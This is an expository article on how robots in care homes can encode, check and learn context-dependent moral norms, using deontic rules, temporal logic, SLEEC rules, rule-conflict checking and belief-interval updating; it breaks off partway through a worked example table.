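# How robots plan and act under moral norms that depend on context

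## What a robot needs in order to follow moral norms

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence and robotics that tries to build machines whose behaviour meets people's ethical expectations. Much of the work concerns norms, the rules by which a community forbids some actions, requires others and permits the rest. People switch between norms without much thought, for example when they talk freely in a café and then whisper in a library. A robot that works among people has to make the same adjustments while it is choosing what to do, because checking a norm after acting is too late to prevent a violation.

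The problem has become a practical one in the care of old people. *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients* (CBS News, February 2026) describes assistive robots beginning to appear in nursing homes and day centres across the United States. The robot shown mostly played music and ran trivia games. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Global Times, August 2026) describes a wheeled robot in a Shenzhen nursing home that delivers necessities to residents' rooms, folds clothes and chats. Both news features rely heavily on the people who run or sell the robots, so they are evidence that such robots are in use but provide little evidence of how well they behave.

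### Norms and contexts

A norm is a community's rule that an action or state is forbidden, obligatory or permitted in a given context, such as "No phone calls in the quiet carriage". To distinguish norms from other regularities, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) adds that enough members of the community must follow the rule and demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a common preference because nobody demands it. The definition does not require punishment, since a rule that nobody has ever had to enforce can still be a norm.

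The deontic operator is the part of a norm that specifies whether an action is forbidden, obligatory or permitted. Smoking on a hospital ward is forbidden, washing hands before surgery is obligatory, and sitting in an empty waiting-room chair is permitted.

Context means the facts about place, people, time and past events that decide whether a norm applies. For example, a nurse keeps her voice down at night in a corridor where the day shift chats. Malle and colleagues also include the type of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. When they asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene. They call this initial research, and asking about one scene at a time probably invites scene-specific answers. Even if the true share is much lower, a robot that followed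 the same rules everywhere would often apply the wrong norms.

### Three norms in a care home

Take a robot that carries medicine, water and laundry around a care home and answers when residents speak to it. Three norms hold there:

- N1: when a visitor is present, naming a resident's medicine aloud is forbidden.
- N2: when the robot has promised to return by a time, returning by then is obligatory.
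- N3: when a door is closed, entering without an answer is forbidden, unless an alarm sounds.

N1 depends on who is in the room, and N2 depends on the time and on something the robot said earlier. N3 has an exception, a condition under which the norm stops applying: the care home permits the robot to go in while the alarm sounds. None of the three norms concerns an act that is always wrong. For example, telling a resident which tablet she is about to swallow is a useful part of the robot's job when the two are alone.

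The robot needs a description of its world before it can act. A planner is a program that searches for a way to reach a goal, and a planning domain is the formal list of facts and actions it works with. Here the facts might include "the door of room 12 is closed", and the actions might include "knock", "enter" and "hand over the cup". A precondition is what must be true before the robot can take an action. For example, the robot must be holding the cup before it can hand it over. An effect is what the action makes true, in this case that the resident has the cup. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, such as fetching the cup, going to room 12, knocking, waiting for an answer, entering and handing over the cup.

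Action selection is the choice of what to do now. If one resident wants water and another has dropped a blanket, the robot has to choose whom to help first. Some robots select actions without a plan, by taking whichever available action serves the most pressing goal. The actions come from components, which are separately running programs that provide actions or information to each other. For example, a speech component provides "say", and the component that drives the wheels provides "go to".

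### Ethics in the design and ethics in the reasoning

Engineers have long made machines behave acceptably without giving them any norms. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents. His examples are a cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right amount, and a device that warns pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what it should do, even when principles conflict. The weakest of Moor's four kinds, the ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions help or harm people, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The strongest, the full ethical agent, has an explicit agent's abilities along with consciousness, intentionality and free will, as an ordinary adult does. Moor thinks that robot ethics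 should aim for explicit agents, because implicit agency is too modest a goal and full agency is too ambitious for now.

A care-home robot whose speech program contained no drug names would follow N1 implicitly, but if a resident asked in private what the white pill was, the robot could not name it.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues against relying on design alone. Built-in precautions work in the situations that designers foresaw, but nobody can foresee every use of a robot in every setting. He imagines a warehouse robot that stops abruptly when its obstacle avoidance detects a worker dashing past, causing the worker to run into it and get hurt. His examples are all hypothetical, so they show how such failures can happen but not how common they are.

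Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between implicit and explicit ethical agency. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, hold that an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate it, however much computation the agent performs. They set two conditions for explicit agency. The theory that best predicts the agent's behaviour must identify certain actions as ethical, and it must be impossible to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of them.

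If the care-home robot's planner discards every plan that breaks N1, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would call the robot implicit, because it cannot choose to break the rule. Moor would presumably call it explicit, since it applies a general rule to the situation at hand. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues care about the label partly for legal reasons. If an implicit agent misbehaves, the product is defective and ordinary product liability applies, whereas an explicit agent's failure need not be a defect. But they also think that most important norms are too vague and too sensitive to context to be of much use without reasoning. What matters in practice to the builder is whether the robot stores its norms as data that a program can read, compare with the present context and revise, which is possible under either label.

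### Why a list of forbidden actions fails

The simplest way to store norms as data is a list of forbidden actions that the robot checks before acting. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* that their own robot software used to work roughly like this. Regardless of context, it never took a forbidden action or one known to directly cause a forbidden state.

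A list of banned actions can only ban an act everywhere or nowhere. If it bans naming a medicine aloud, the robot cannot answer a resident who asks about her pill, but without the ban the robot may read out her prescription in front of the neighbours. The list handles N2 even worse, because failing to return by four o'clock is not a single action that it could ban. The robot fails to return by doing a series of other things, each harmless in itself.

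Scheutz considers a series of fixes to the list of forbidden actions and shows the problem each one leaves. Suppose a robot has the rule "in situation S, do A", and A is wrong in S. A check against the list stops the robot, which then stands still. Standing still may also be wrong, so the designer adds inaction to the list and tells the robot to pick the best action that remains, but sometimes none does. The designer could then fall back on utility, a number for how good an action is from the robot's point of view, but that number may not reflect how serious each wrong is. If the designer adds moral terms to the number, those terms must be weighed against practical concerns such as energy use. A robot might call for help and wait beside a badly wounded person because carrying him would use too much energy.

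The list could plausibly be empty in practice. In another of Scheutz's cases, a patient in severe pain asks a care robot for medication. The robot must consult a supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. Giving the drug would break one duty, and refusing would break another.

A list of impermissible actions can vary with the situation. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe an early version in which the software passes a set of impermissible actions into each action script, a stored sequence of actions, when the script starts. This partly answers the "everywhere or nowhere" complaint. But something still has to work out which set suits the context, and if a visitor walks in halfway through the script, the robot is still using a set chosen before she arrived.

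### The three difficulties

To follow moral norms, a robot has to handle three problems: norms change with context, an acceptable first step can make a forbidden later step necessary, and separate programs supply the robot's actions. Jackson and colleagues identified these as gaps in earlier work on human–robot interaction. They built a planner-based system to address them and tried it in one simple scenario.

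The first difficulty is partly one of perception, since a robot cannot apply N1 if it fails to notice the visitor. The robot must also give the rule of this particular house priority over custom. A robot that serves elders first may be following the household's rule or repeating what is usual. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, distinguishes the two by taking cases that a model has passed and reversing the rule, so that children come before elders, across 11 episodes. *NormAct* (2026) tests norms that nobody states. It gives a planner a first-person view of a scene and an ordinary goal, and checks whether the resulting behaviour also respects a norm such as keeping out of private rooms, which is close to N3. Researchers were still designing tests of this kind in 2026, which suggests that the first gap has not closed.

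For the second difficulty, suppose the robot promises at three o'clock to be back by half past, and then accepts an errand in the far wing that takes forty minutes. Neither accepting the errand nor any step along the corridor breaks a norm, so a one-step check, which tests only the next action, passes every move. By the time the conflict with the promise is apparent, the robot can no longer get back on time. Only look-ahead, which tests the whole course of action, including the later steps that an early one makes necessary, would catch the problem at three o'clock.

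The third difficulty is that people build robots whose components can join or leave while the robot is running. Whoever wrote N1 may have had the speech component in mind. If a technician later installs another component that reads medicine labels aloud for residents with poor sight, the robot has a new way of breaking the norm, even though the norm hasn't changed. Checking a plan against the norms therefore requires an up-to-date account of what every component can do and what effects each action has.

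The closest predecessor that Jackson and colleagues discuss supports the claim that earlier work had missed these needs. This system, by Briggs and Scheutz, translated spoken commands into logic and checked whether the robot was permitted to carry them out. It considered only the immediate action and could not detect a change of context by itself. Outside human–robot interaction, the gap in planning beyond the immediate action was narrower. Malle and colleagues had already cited an algorithm that expresses norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, and minimises the total penalty for violating them over time.

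### Moral competence

Checking plans against norms is only part of what people expect of one another. The psychologist Bertram Malle and Scheutz set out a fuller account in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014). They divide human moral competence into four components and propose each as a candidate for robots:

1. a system of norms, with the language and concepts for communicating about them;
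2. moral cognition and affect, which cover judging events in the light of norms and responding to them emotionally;
3. moral decision making and action;
4. moral communication, such as explaining or justifying what one did.

In the care home, the first component contains N1 to N3. The second lets the robot recognise that reading out a prescription in front of others violated a norm, and the third keeps it from reading one out in such a setting. The fourth lets it explain to a visitor why it will not discuss her father's tablets. The three difficulties mostly concern the second and third components.

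The account starts from human beings, so a robot may not need everything on the list. Affect is the doubtful item, because a robot could follow all three norms without anything like empathy. Scheutz and Malle include affect for the more modest reason that a model of how people feel about violations helps a robot predict what people will expect of it.

In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) argue that people learn norms flexibly, store them in structured form, activate them according to context and keep updating them. In a later chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz say that programming the whole network of human norms in advance is impossible, and conclude that robots will have to learn the norms that matter where they work. If most norms apply in only one setting, the number to program grows with every new setting,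 which makes learning hard to avoid for a robot that goes everywhere.

In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues suggest how obligations, permissions and prohibitions could enter a robot's planning. An obligation creates a goal, a permission confirms a goal the robot already has, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal when an action or consequence along the way is prohibited. Comparing every possible course of action with every norm would soon exceed what a computer can do in the time available, so they suggest limiting the contexts in which the robot can find itself. A robot that stays in one building is therefore an easier case, and one of their two examples is a nursing-home robot.

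## Writing norms as rules with a context

A planner cannot use N1 as an English sentence. Someone first has to rewrite it using the facts and actions of the planning domain. Jackson and colleagues give every norm the same form:

```
C ⇒ op(x)
```

C is the context, op is the deontic operator, and x is an action, a state or a set of them. To rewrite N1, the author picks out the condition (a visitor is present), the operator (forbidden) and what it governs (naming a medicine aloud), and gives each a name that the planning domain also uses:

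```
visitor-present ⇒ forbidden(name-medicine)
```

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, write the context as a list of conditions on the left of the rule. They also allow "not" in front of the operator, so "talking is not obligatory in a library" is also a norm. Their full version gives each norm a belief interval, a lower and an upper bound on how strongly the evidence supports it. They also point out that the operator need not belong to a special logic, since a program can treat "forbidden" as an ordinary label that it attaches to an agent and an action.

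### Constraints on the steps of a plan

Jackson and colleagues turn each norm into a constraint that every step of a plan must satisfy. If k is the number of a step and C⟨k⟩ means that C holds at step k, the two translations are:

```
C ⇒ forbidden(x):   for every k, not (C⟨k⟩ and x⟨k⟩)
C ⇒ obligatory(x):  for every k, not (C⟨k⟩ and not x⟨k⟩)
```

A prohibition means that C and x never occur together, and an obligation means that C never occurs without x. Suppose a resident asks what her tablet is while her son is visiting, and the robot considers going to her room, handing over the cup and naming the tablet. At the third step, visitor-present and name-medicine are both true, so the plan breaks the prohibition and the planner has to reject it. If the robot first asks the son to wait outside, visitor-present is false by the time it names the tablet, and the plan is allowed. The constraint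 lets the robot avoid a prohibition by changing the context. That is acceptable here, but if the robot sent visitors out whenever it had something to say, it would need another norm to limit this.

The paper gives no constraint for "permitted". A permission on its own doesn't need one, because it rules out no plans. The omission matters only when a permission is meant to lift a ban, as in N3.

The second limit is that an obligation must be met at every step where its context holds. This works for a standing duty, such as keeping the lid on a hot drink while carrying it. But if C is "the robot has promised to return" and x is "return", the robot would have to be returning at every step from the promise onwards, whereas N2 requires it to return only once, in time.

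Temporal logic can express this, because its operators refer to later steps. A first attempt might be "always, if the robot makes a promise, it eventually returns", but a robot that came back at midnight would satisfy it. For a promise to be back by half past three, the formula needs "until":

```
always (promise → (not half-past until arrive))
```

"A until B" requires B to come true at some step and A to hold at every step before it. The robot therefore has to arrive, and half past three must not have passed before it does. "Arrive" has to mean the event of coming back. If it meant being in the room, the robot would satisfy the formula the moment it made the promise, because it would still be there.

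The author can write N2 in the simpler form by adding a fact "promise-due", which becomes true at half past three, and a fact "has-returned", which stays true once the robot is back. The norm promise-due ⇒ obligatory(has-returned) is then an ordinary constraint on each step. However, a plan that ends at twenty past three with the robot still in the far wing would satisfy this norm, since promise-due is never true during the plan. The "until" formula rejects that plan because it requires the robot to arrive before the plan ends.

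### Actions or states

A norm can apply to an action or to the state that the action brings about. Jackson and colleagues tested a norm that forbids a robot to take pictures in a washroom. They wrote it as a condition on the state, requiring that at every step either "did-takepicture" is false or the robot is not in the washroom. Their software adds a fact like "did-takepicture" as an effect of every action. If nothing resets the fact, a robot that photographs the lab in the morning cannot enter the washroom in the afternoon, even to mop the floor. Their trial would probably not have exposed this problem, because the robot planned separately in each room and never carried the plans out.

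Norms on states are still useful for a robot whose components change. A norm that forbids any state in which a visitor has learned what medicine a resident takes covers speech, a program that reads labels aloud and a screen that displays the prescription. A norm on the action "say" covers only speech. But somebody has to record that effect for every action that can cause it, and the norm won't rule out an action that lacks the record.

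If the author writes N3 as "door-closed and not answered ⇒ forbidden(enter)", no step can violate it in most planning domains, because a robot can enter a room only when the door is open. The robot can open the door itself and drive in without an answer. A safer context uses a fact such as "found-closed", which becomes true when the robot reaches a closed door and stays true until someone inside answers.

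### What to do about actions that no norm mentions

A rulebook will not cover most of what a robot could do, so its author must decide whether the robot may take actions that the rules don't mention. If it may, a care-home robot that is later fitted with an arm would be allowed to open residents' letters if nobody had thought to forbid it. Forbidding every unlisted action makes the robot safer but may leave it of little use.

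Experiments by Sarathy and colleagues suggest how incomplete a list of permissions would be. They showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked one group what a person is allowed to do there. In that group, only 32% of those who saw the library mentioned using computers. In a second experiment, they asked other people whether the seven actions named most often for the library, including computer use, were permitted, and 99% of the answers were yes. A robot that relied on the permissions people volunteer would refuse to do many things that almost everyone accepts.

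Malle and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the robot compares a new goal with the short list of things it is supposed to do in the present context and asks for clarification if the goal is not on the list. This works if there is someone to ask and the robot doesn't have to ask every few minutes.

### How finely to divide contexts

The simplest contexts are places. The robot in the 2021 trial distinguished a corridor, a lab, a washroom and a study room. But place labels are too coarse for N1, since a visitor can be in any room of a care home. Writing a separate set of norms for every combination of facts quickly becomes unmanageable, because ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations.

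Malle and colleagues describe two ways for a robot to activate norms. It can decide which overall context it is in and load all the norms for that context, or it can let single features, such as a chair or someone giving a speech, activate norms one by one. With features, whoever writes the rules doesn't have to name every combination, because each rule includes only the facts it depends on. But the right norms must then emerge from whichever features occur together. With an overall label such as "library", the robot loads all the norms for that context even when it has seen only the bookshelves.

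How much norms appear to differ between places depends on how people are asked about them. Sarathy and colleagues took the seven permitted actions that people named most often for each of eight scenes, 56 in all, and found that only 5 appeared in more than one scene. But when they asked whether actions named for other scenes were allowed in the present one, people said yes 66.1% of the time. This supports the suspicion that asking about one scene at a time makes norms look more specific than they are. Someone writing a robot's rules could reasonably start with general rules for the whole building and add narrower ones where a room or situation needs them.

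### Rules for roles

N1 refers to visitors and residents, but the robot meets particular people. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, separate roles from the people who fill them. They define an "institution", a social arrangement such as a football match or a sale, by four sets: roles, actions, artifacts (the objects that matter to it) and norms. A norm applies a qualifier such as "must", "must not", "at" or "before" to a role, an action and an artifact or another role. In a sale, for instance, the buyer must pay with a form of payment and must pay before receiving the goods.

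A domain accompanies the institution and lists the actual agents, objects and behaviours, what each agent can do with each object, and the properties that change over time. A grounding links the institution to the domain. For example, when children play football in a meadow, two trees count as goalposts, Tom as the goalkeeper and kicking the ball as attacking. The same rules regulate a match between robots when the grounding is different.

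The framework has two tests. A grounding is admissible if every role has an allowed number of players and each player can do what the role requires. A robot without legs could still play football if pushing the ball counted as kicking it. A course of events adheres to the institution if it satisfies every norm, given what the qualifiers mean in that domain. In one example, a robot pays Sally for a battery and she hands it cash instead of the battery. The grounding is still admissible, but the events don't count as a sale.

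Tomic and colleagues also define "must" differently from the obligation above. They take it to mean doing the action at least once in the course of events, and mention that an author could choose a stricter meaning. A robot that returned an hour late would satisfy their definition, so N2 would need a qualifier with a deadline.

The researchers demonstrated the framework with a game in which a runner visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher follows. Two robots played first. To let a child take over as the runner, the researchers changed only the grounding, not the norms. This one game in one laboratory shows that separating the norms from their grounding can work on real robots, but not how often it fails.

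The benefit is clear in a care home, where staff and visitors change every day but N1 stays the same. Two limits would matter there. Each agent can have only one role in an institution, which is awkward when a nurse visits her mother there on her day off. The paper also leaves overlapping institutions to later work, such as a children's game played inside a school with its own rules.

### Exceptions and priorities

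The alarm exception in N3 belongs inside the context:

```
found-closed and not answered and not alarm ⇒ forbidden(enter)
```

Once the alarm sounds, the context is false and the constraint no longer stops the robot. It may be tempting to keep the ban short and write the exception as a norm of its own:

```
found-closed and not answered ⇒ forbidden(enter)
alarm ⇒ permitted(enter)
```

A human reader would take this to mean the same thing, but the planner processes it differently. The permission produces no constraint, and the ban still applies during a fire, so the robot stays in the corridor. Changing "permitted" to "obligatory" makes things worse. At any step where the alarm is sounding and nobody has answered the door, one norm forbids entering and the other requires it, so the planner finds no plan, not even one for fetching a nurse.

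The problem comes from the "if … then" of classical logic, where adding facts never cancels a conclusion. If a closed door and no answer are enough to make entering forbidden, they are still enough when there is also an alarm. Malle and colleagues also consider this kind of "if … then" a poor fit for norms, and cite a 1963 puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about duties that arise when someone fails in another duty. For example, the robot ought to be back by half past three, and if it is going to be late, it ought to tell the resident. When such duties are written in simple logic, the sentences tend either to contradict each other or to include one that follows from the others. Malle and colleagues propose writing a norm as a direct relation between an action and a context. They also let the operator take any value from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), which helps when a robot has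 to weigh conflicting norms.

The author can also handle the alarm with a priority, keeping the ban (N3) and the permission as separate norms and adding that the permission wins. Suppose another norm bans the robot from quarantined rooms. If the alarm permission outranks every ban on entering, it also lets the robot into those rooms, whereas an exception inside N3 leaves the quarantine rule in force. Ranking norms in pairs avoids this problem, because the author can place the permission above N3 without placing it above the quarantine rule.

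### SLEEC rules

SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC rules in 2022, along with a procedure for lawyers, ethicists and other specialists to develop them for a particular machine. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes each rule as a default response that may be followed by clauses replacing it under stated conditions. The rules govern how a machine responds to events, not its overall goals.

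Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse Townsend's example from a nursing home. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. They translate the rule into three ordinary "if … then" statements:

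- if the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains;
- if the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and say why;
- if the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

Each exception has become part of a condition, as the alarm did in N3. Troquard and colleagues argue that "unless" implies less than it seems to. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not imply that she stays away when she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. Similarly, "forbidden unless an alarm sounds" means that N3 does not apply during an alarm, but it does not require the robot to go in.

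On this reading, "p unless q" means the same as "p or q". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that this causes inconsistencies when there are several exceptions, because "p or q or r" differs from "(p or q) and (p or r)". Suppose the care home's staff add a second exception to N3, for a resident who has fallen. A single rule with both exceptions keeps the robot out only if there is neither an alarm nor a fall. Two rules with one exception each also keep it out when there is an alarm but no fall, because the rule whose only exception is a fall still applies. The 2026 paper nests the exceptions inside one another to keep their order clear. Troquard and colleagues also nest them when they translate a full rule, so the objection mainly affects a bare "unless" without an "in which case".

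Engineers have since turned the pattern into a small programming language with fixed keywords. In this language N2 and N3 could be:

```
when PromiseMade then Return within 30 minutes

when EntryRequested and foundClosed and (not answered)
then not Enter within 5 minutes
unless alarmSounding
```

Capitalised names are events, and the others are measures, which the robot can read at any time. "Within" makes N2 easy to write. A standing ban such as N1 is harder to write, because the rule's author has to tie it to an event, perhaps a question about medicine, and choose how long it lasts. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, remove the "unless" before they analyse a rule. For example, "when the user asks, open the curtains within 30 minutes unless she is underdressed" becomes "when the user asks and is not underdressed,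 open the curtains within 30 minutes".

Published accounts of the rules differ on chains of exceptions, so these chains still need care. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) let the outermost exception that applies decide the response. In the translation by Troquard and colleagues, a later exception counts only if the earlier ones also hold. An example is the rule "stay out, unless an alarm sounds, in which case enter, unless the resident is bathing, in which case call a nurse". If the resident is bathing and no alarm is sounding, the translation keeps the robot outside, while Calinescu and colleagues' reading appears to make it call a nurse for every bath.

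### Checking a set of rules

When several specialists write rules for the same robot, the rules can clash in ways none of them intended. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs five checks on such rules. The examples below apply these checks to the care home.

| Check | What it finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A rule that nobody can ever trigger without a violation | One rule requires the robot to read out a medicine list on request, and another forbids it |
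| Situational conflict | Rules that clash only in some situations | The robot must answer medicine questions within a minute, and N1 forbids it while a visitor is present |
| Redundancy | A rule that adds nothing to the others | A ban on naming heart medicine in front of visitors, alongside N1 |
| Over-restrictiveness | Rules that block something the robot must be able to do | N3 without its exception, when the robot has to reach residents in a fire |
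| Insufficiency | Rules that still allow a known harm | N1 lets the robot show the prescription on its screen |

Conflicts should be repaired before redundancies because, as *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, a vacuous conflict can make a sound rule look redundant. If any request for a medicine list already leads to a violation, a third rule about such requests changes nothing, and an author might delete it.

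Calinescu and colleagues give an example of conflicting rules for a home-care robot. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but forbids calling for four minutes if the person does not assent. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot has to call before the ban ends. (Their discussion gives the ban as three minutes, although the rule says four. A three-minute ban would avoid a conflict in this case, but not if the alarm sounded at the moment of the fall.) They resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. This allows the emergency call in time, but a person's refusal now holds the robot back for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. A repair that passes the checker can still change what the rule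 protects, so the people who wrote the rule need to see the new version.

More seriously, the same pair of rules would have forbidden the robot to call for help when it was needed most, because an unconscious person cannot assent. The repair limits the ban to responsive people, so the robot must be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a reaction.

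One of the two main checking methods compares rules in pairs, using a model of the robot's possible sequences of events. The other, which LEGOS-SLEEC uses, translates the whole set of rules into logic and searches for a situation that satisfies or breaks it. Comparing pairs can miss a conflict among three or more rules. Suppose the robot must answer a resident's question about her pills, must report every such answer to the nurse, and must not report the question to anyone. It can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three.

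Some conflicts arise only during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports one that LEGOS-SLEEC found in a patient-monitoring system. While the system is monitoring a patient outdoors, she withdraws part of her consent to being tracked. Continuing would violate her new consent and stopping would violate the monitoring goal, so the controller has no permitted action.

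Feng and colleagues report 62 such issues in 233 rules, which eight people, including ethicists, lawyers and engineers, wrote for nine case studies. Kolyakov and colleagues describe what seems to be the same exercise but report 40 issues for the same number of rules. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from how they counted. Either way, people who were trying to be careful produced about one issue for every four to six rules.

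The evidence that the tools help people repair the faults is weaker. Kolyakov and colleagues gave four people, a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor, some cases in an older version of the tool and others in a new version with shorter explanations. All four were faster with the new version. But the cases differed, the new version also autocompleted the user's typing, and the experiment measured time rather than the quality of the repairs. The explanations of insufficiency helped less when the tool listed more than four rules that might need changing.

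### Do exceptions ever end?

N3 has exceptions that its author did not write down. The robot should probably enter if it hears a resident choking, if water is running out under the door, or if a deaf resident has asked it never to wait for an answer. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and concede that it is hard to tell when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient.

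Defeasible logic was designed for rules of this kind. Its rules support a conclusion unless something stronger stands against it, and new information can overturn the conclusion. Defeasible deontic logic applies the idea to obligations, prohibitions and permissions. N3 becomes two rules and a ranking:

```
r1: found-closed, not answered ⇒ forbidden(enter)
r2: alarm ⇒ permitted(enter)
r2 beats r1
```

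Here the permission defeats the ban. If the home later decides that the robot should stay out during fire drills, the rule author adds a third rule that defeats r2 and leaves the first two unchanged. Many versions also have defeaters, which block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one. For example, "the resident may have fallen" could suspend the ban on entering without establishing that the robot may enter.

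This answers part of the objection. A robot can use an unfinished rule, and people can extend the rule without rewriting it. The robot also does not have to rule out every exception before it acts, because it can assume that an exception is absent until there is evidence for it.

The curtain rule shows how that assumption affects what a robot does when information is missing. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule as a logic program, in which "not dressed" means that the program has no record of the user being dressed. If the robot's camera fails and nothing suggests that the user is distressed, the program keeps the curtains closed. In the classical version, missing information about the user's clothes and distress leads to no conclusion. If the program recorded "undressed" instead of "dressed", the same camera failure would make the robot open the curtains on someone who might be naked.

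Troquard and colleagues doubt that SLEEC rules need a specialised logic, because listing the exceptions in order allows a translation into ordinary logic. They see more use for specialised logics when norms are complex and nobody has yet put them into the SLEEC pattern. Once the rules are translated, deciding whether they imply a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is probably manageable for the few dozen rules of a care home.

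No logic can supply an exception that nobody has thought of. The checks for over-restrictiveness and insufficiency help only in part, because they rely on lists of things the robot must be able to do and harms it must avoid, and people write those lists too. The tool could flag the rule about unconscious people because helping them was part of the robot's stated purpose. Turing's point therefore holds for a robot that might go anywhere, but missing exceptions are fewer and easier to correct when a robot stays in one building, with a known set of actions and staff who can report what went wrong. Whoever writes the rules can also choose the default by asking which error is worse. If the robot is unsure whether a noise behind a closed door is a cry for help, calling a nurse does little harm and doesn't require the robot to enter.

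## Learning which norms hold in which setting

Most of a care home's norms are unwritten, and some differ from home to home. A language model may have learned that people knock before entering a bedroom, but it won't have learned that residents of a particular home expect silence in the conservatory after lunch. Somebody has to collect these local norms, or the robot has to learn them.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose teaching robots norms in stages. For a nurse-assistant robot, designers would survey the community about the settings in which the robot will work, interview the people involved, and read hospital manuals and training materials. They would then put the resulting list of norms into a program without a body, which generates a sequence of actions for a given context and receives feedback from people. Further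 rounds follow in virtual reality, and the physical robot starts work only once people find it reliable. The first list is a draft, so the robot also needs a way to revise its norms as evidence comes in.

### What people know about a setting

The 2017 experiments by Sarathy and colleagues, which supplied the earlier figures on library computers, are examples of such surveys. In the first, each person saw four of eight scenes, including a library and a jogging path, and had 60 seconds per picture to type actions. Some people listed what one is allowed to do there, and others listed what one is not allowed to do or is supposed to do. People agreed strongly about the most typical permissions. For the library, 84% of answers mentioned reading and 68% mentioned studying, and for the jogging path, 87% mentioned walking. People also tended to type the most commonly named actions first.

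In the second experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions per scene, half from that scene's own list and half from the lists of other scenes. For permissions, people accepted 97.2% of a scene's own actions. They accepted 75% of the actions from other scenes' lists for the jogging path, but only 43% for the library. A robot that applied permissions from other settings would therefore make many more mistakes in a library than on a jogging path.

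Prohibitions seem to carry over between settings better than prescriptions do. Malle and colleagues asked 80 people for prescriptions or prohibitions in eight scenes and took the ten most common of each per scene. Of the prescriptions, 87.5% appeared in only one scene, compared with 46% of the prohibitions. A robot entering an unfamiliar room could reasonably keep the prohibitions it learned elsewhere until someone corrects it, but it would have to learn new prescriptions. People also typed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, so a designer collecting prohibitions may do better to offer candidates than to ask an open question.

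All these participants were online workers who looked at photographs and answered questions about what a person may do. People might be less willing to let a robot do some of the same things, such as watching.

### A norm with an interval

A belief-theoretic norm is a rule of the form introduced earlier with a belief interval in front of it:

```
[α, β] :: C ⇒ op(x),   where 0 ≤ α ≤ β ≤ 1
```

The lower bound α of a norm's interval [α, β] is the support the evidence gives the norm. The upper bound β is 1 minus the support for the norm being false. An interval of [1, 1] means the norm certainly holds, [0, 0] that it certainly doesn't, and [0, 1] that the robot has no evidence. The interval comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence in which part of the total weight of 1 can remain uncommitted. If the robot gives a speaker's "that's forbidden" a weight of 0.2, the other 0.8 stays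 on "forbidden or not forbidden" and supports neither.

Sarathy and colleagues update both bounds in the same way after each report:

```
α_new = p1 · α_old + p2 · α_report
β_new = p1 · β_old + p2 · β_report,   where p1 + p2 = 1
```

The weight p1 sets how much the robot relies on what it already believed, and p2 sets how much it relies on the new report. A report of "forbidden" has the interval [1, 1], and a report of "not forbidden" has [0, 0].

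Suppose the robot wants to know whether phone calls are forbidden in the care home's library. It asks four people it considers reliable, with p2 = 0.2, and then a visitor who may be thinking of another room, with p2 = 0.05. (The weights are chosen for illustration.)

| Report | p2 | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | [0.00, 1.00] | 1.00 |
| Nurse: forbidden | 0.2 | [0.20, 1.00] | 0.80 |
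| Resident: forbidden | 0.2 | [0.36, 1.00] | 0.64 |
| Volunteer: forbidden | 0.2 | [0.49, 1.00] | 0.51 |
| Cook: not forbidden | 0.2 | [0.39, 0.80] | 0.41 |
| Visitor: not forbidden | 0.05 | [0.37, 0.76] | 0.39 |

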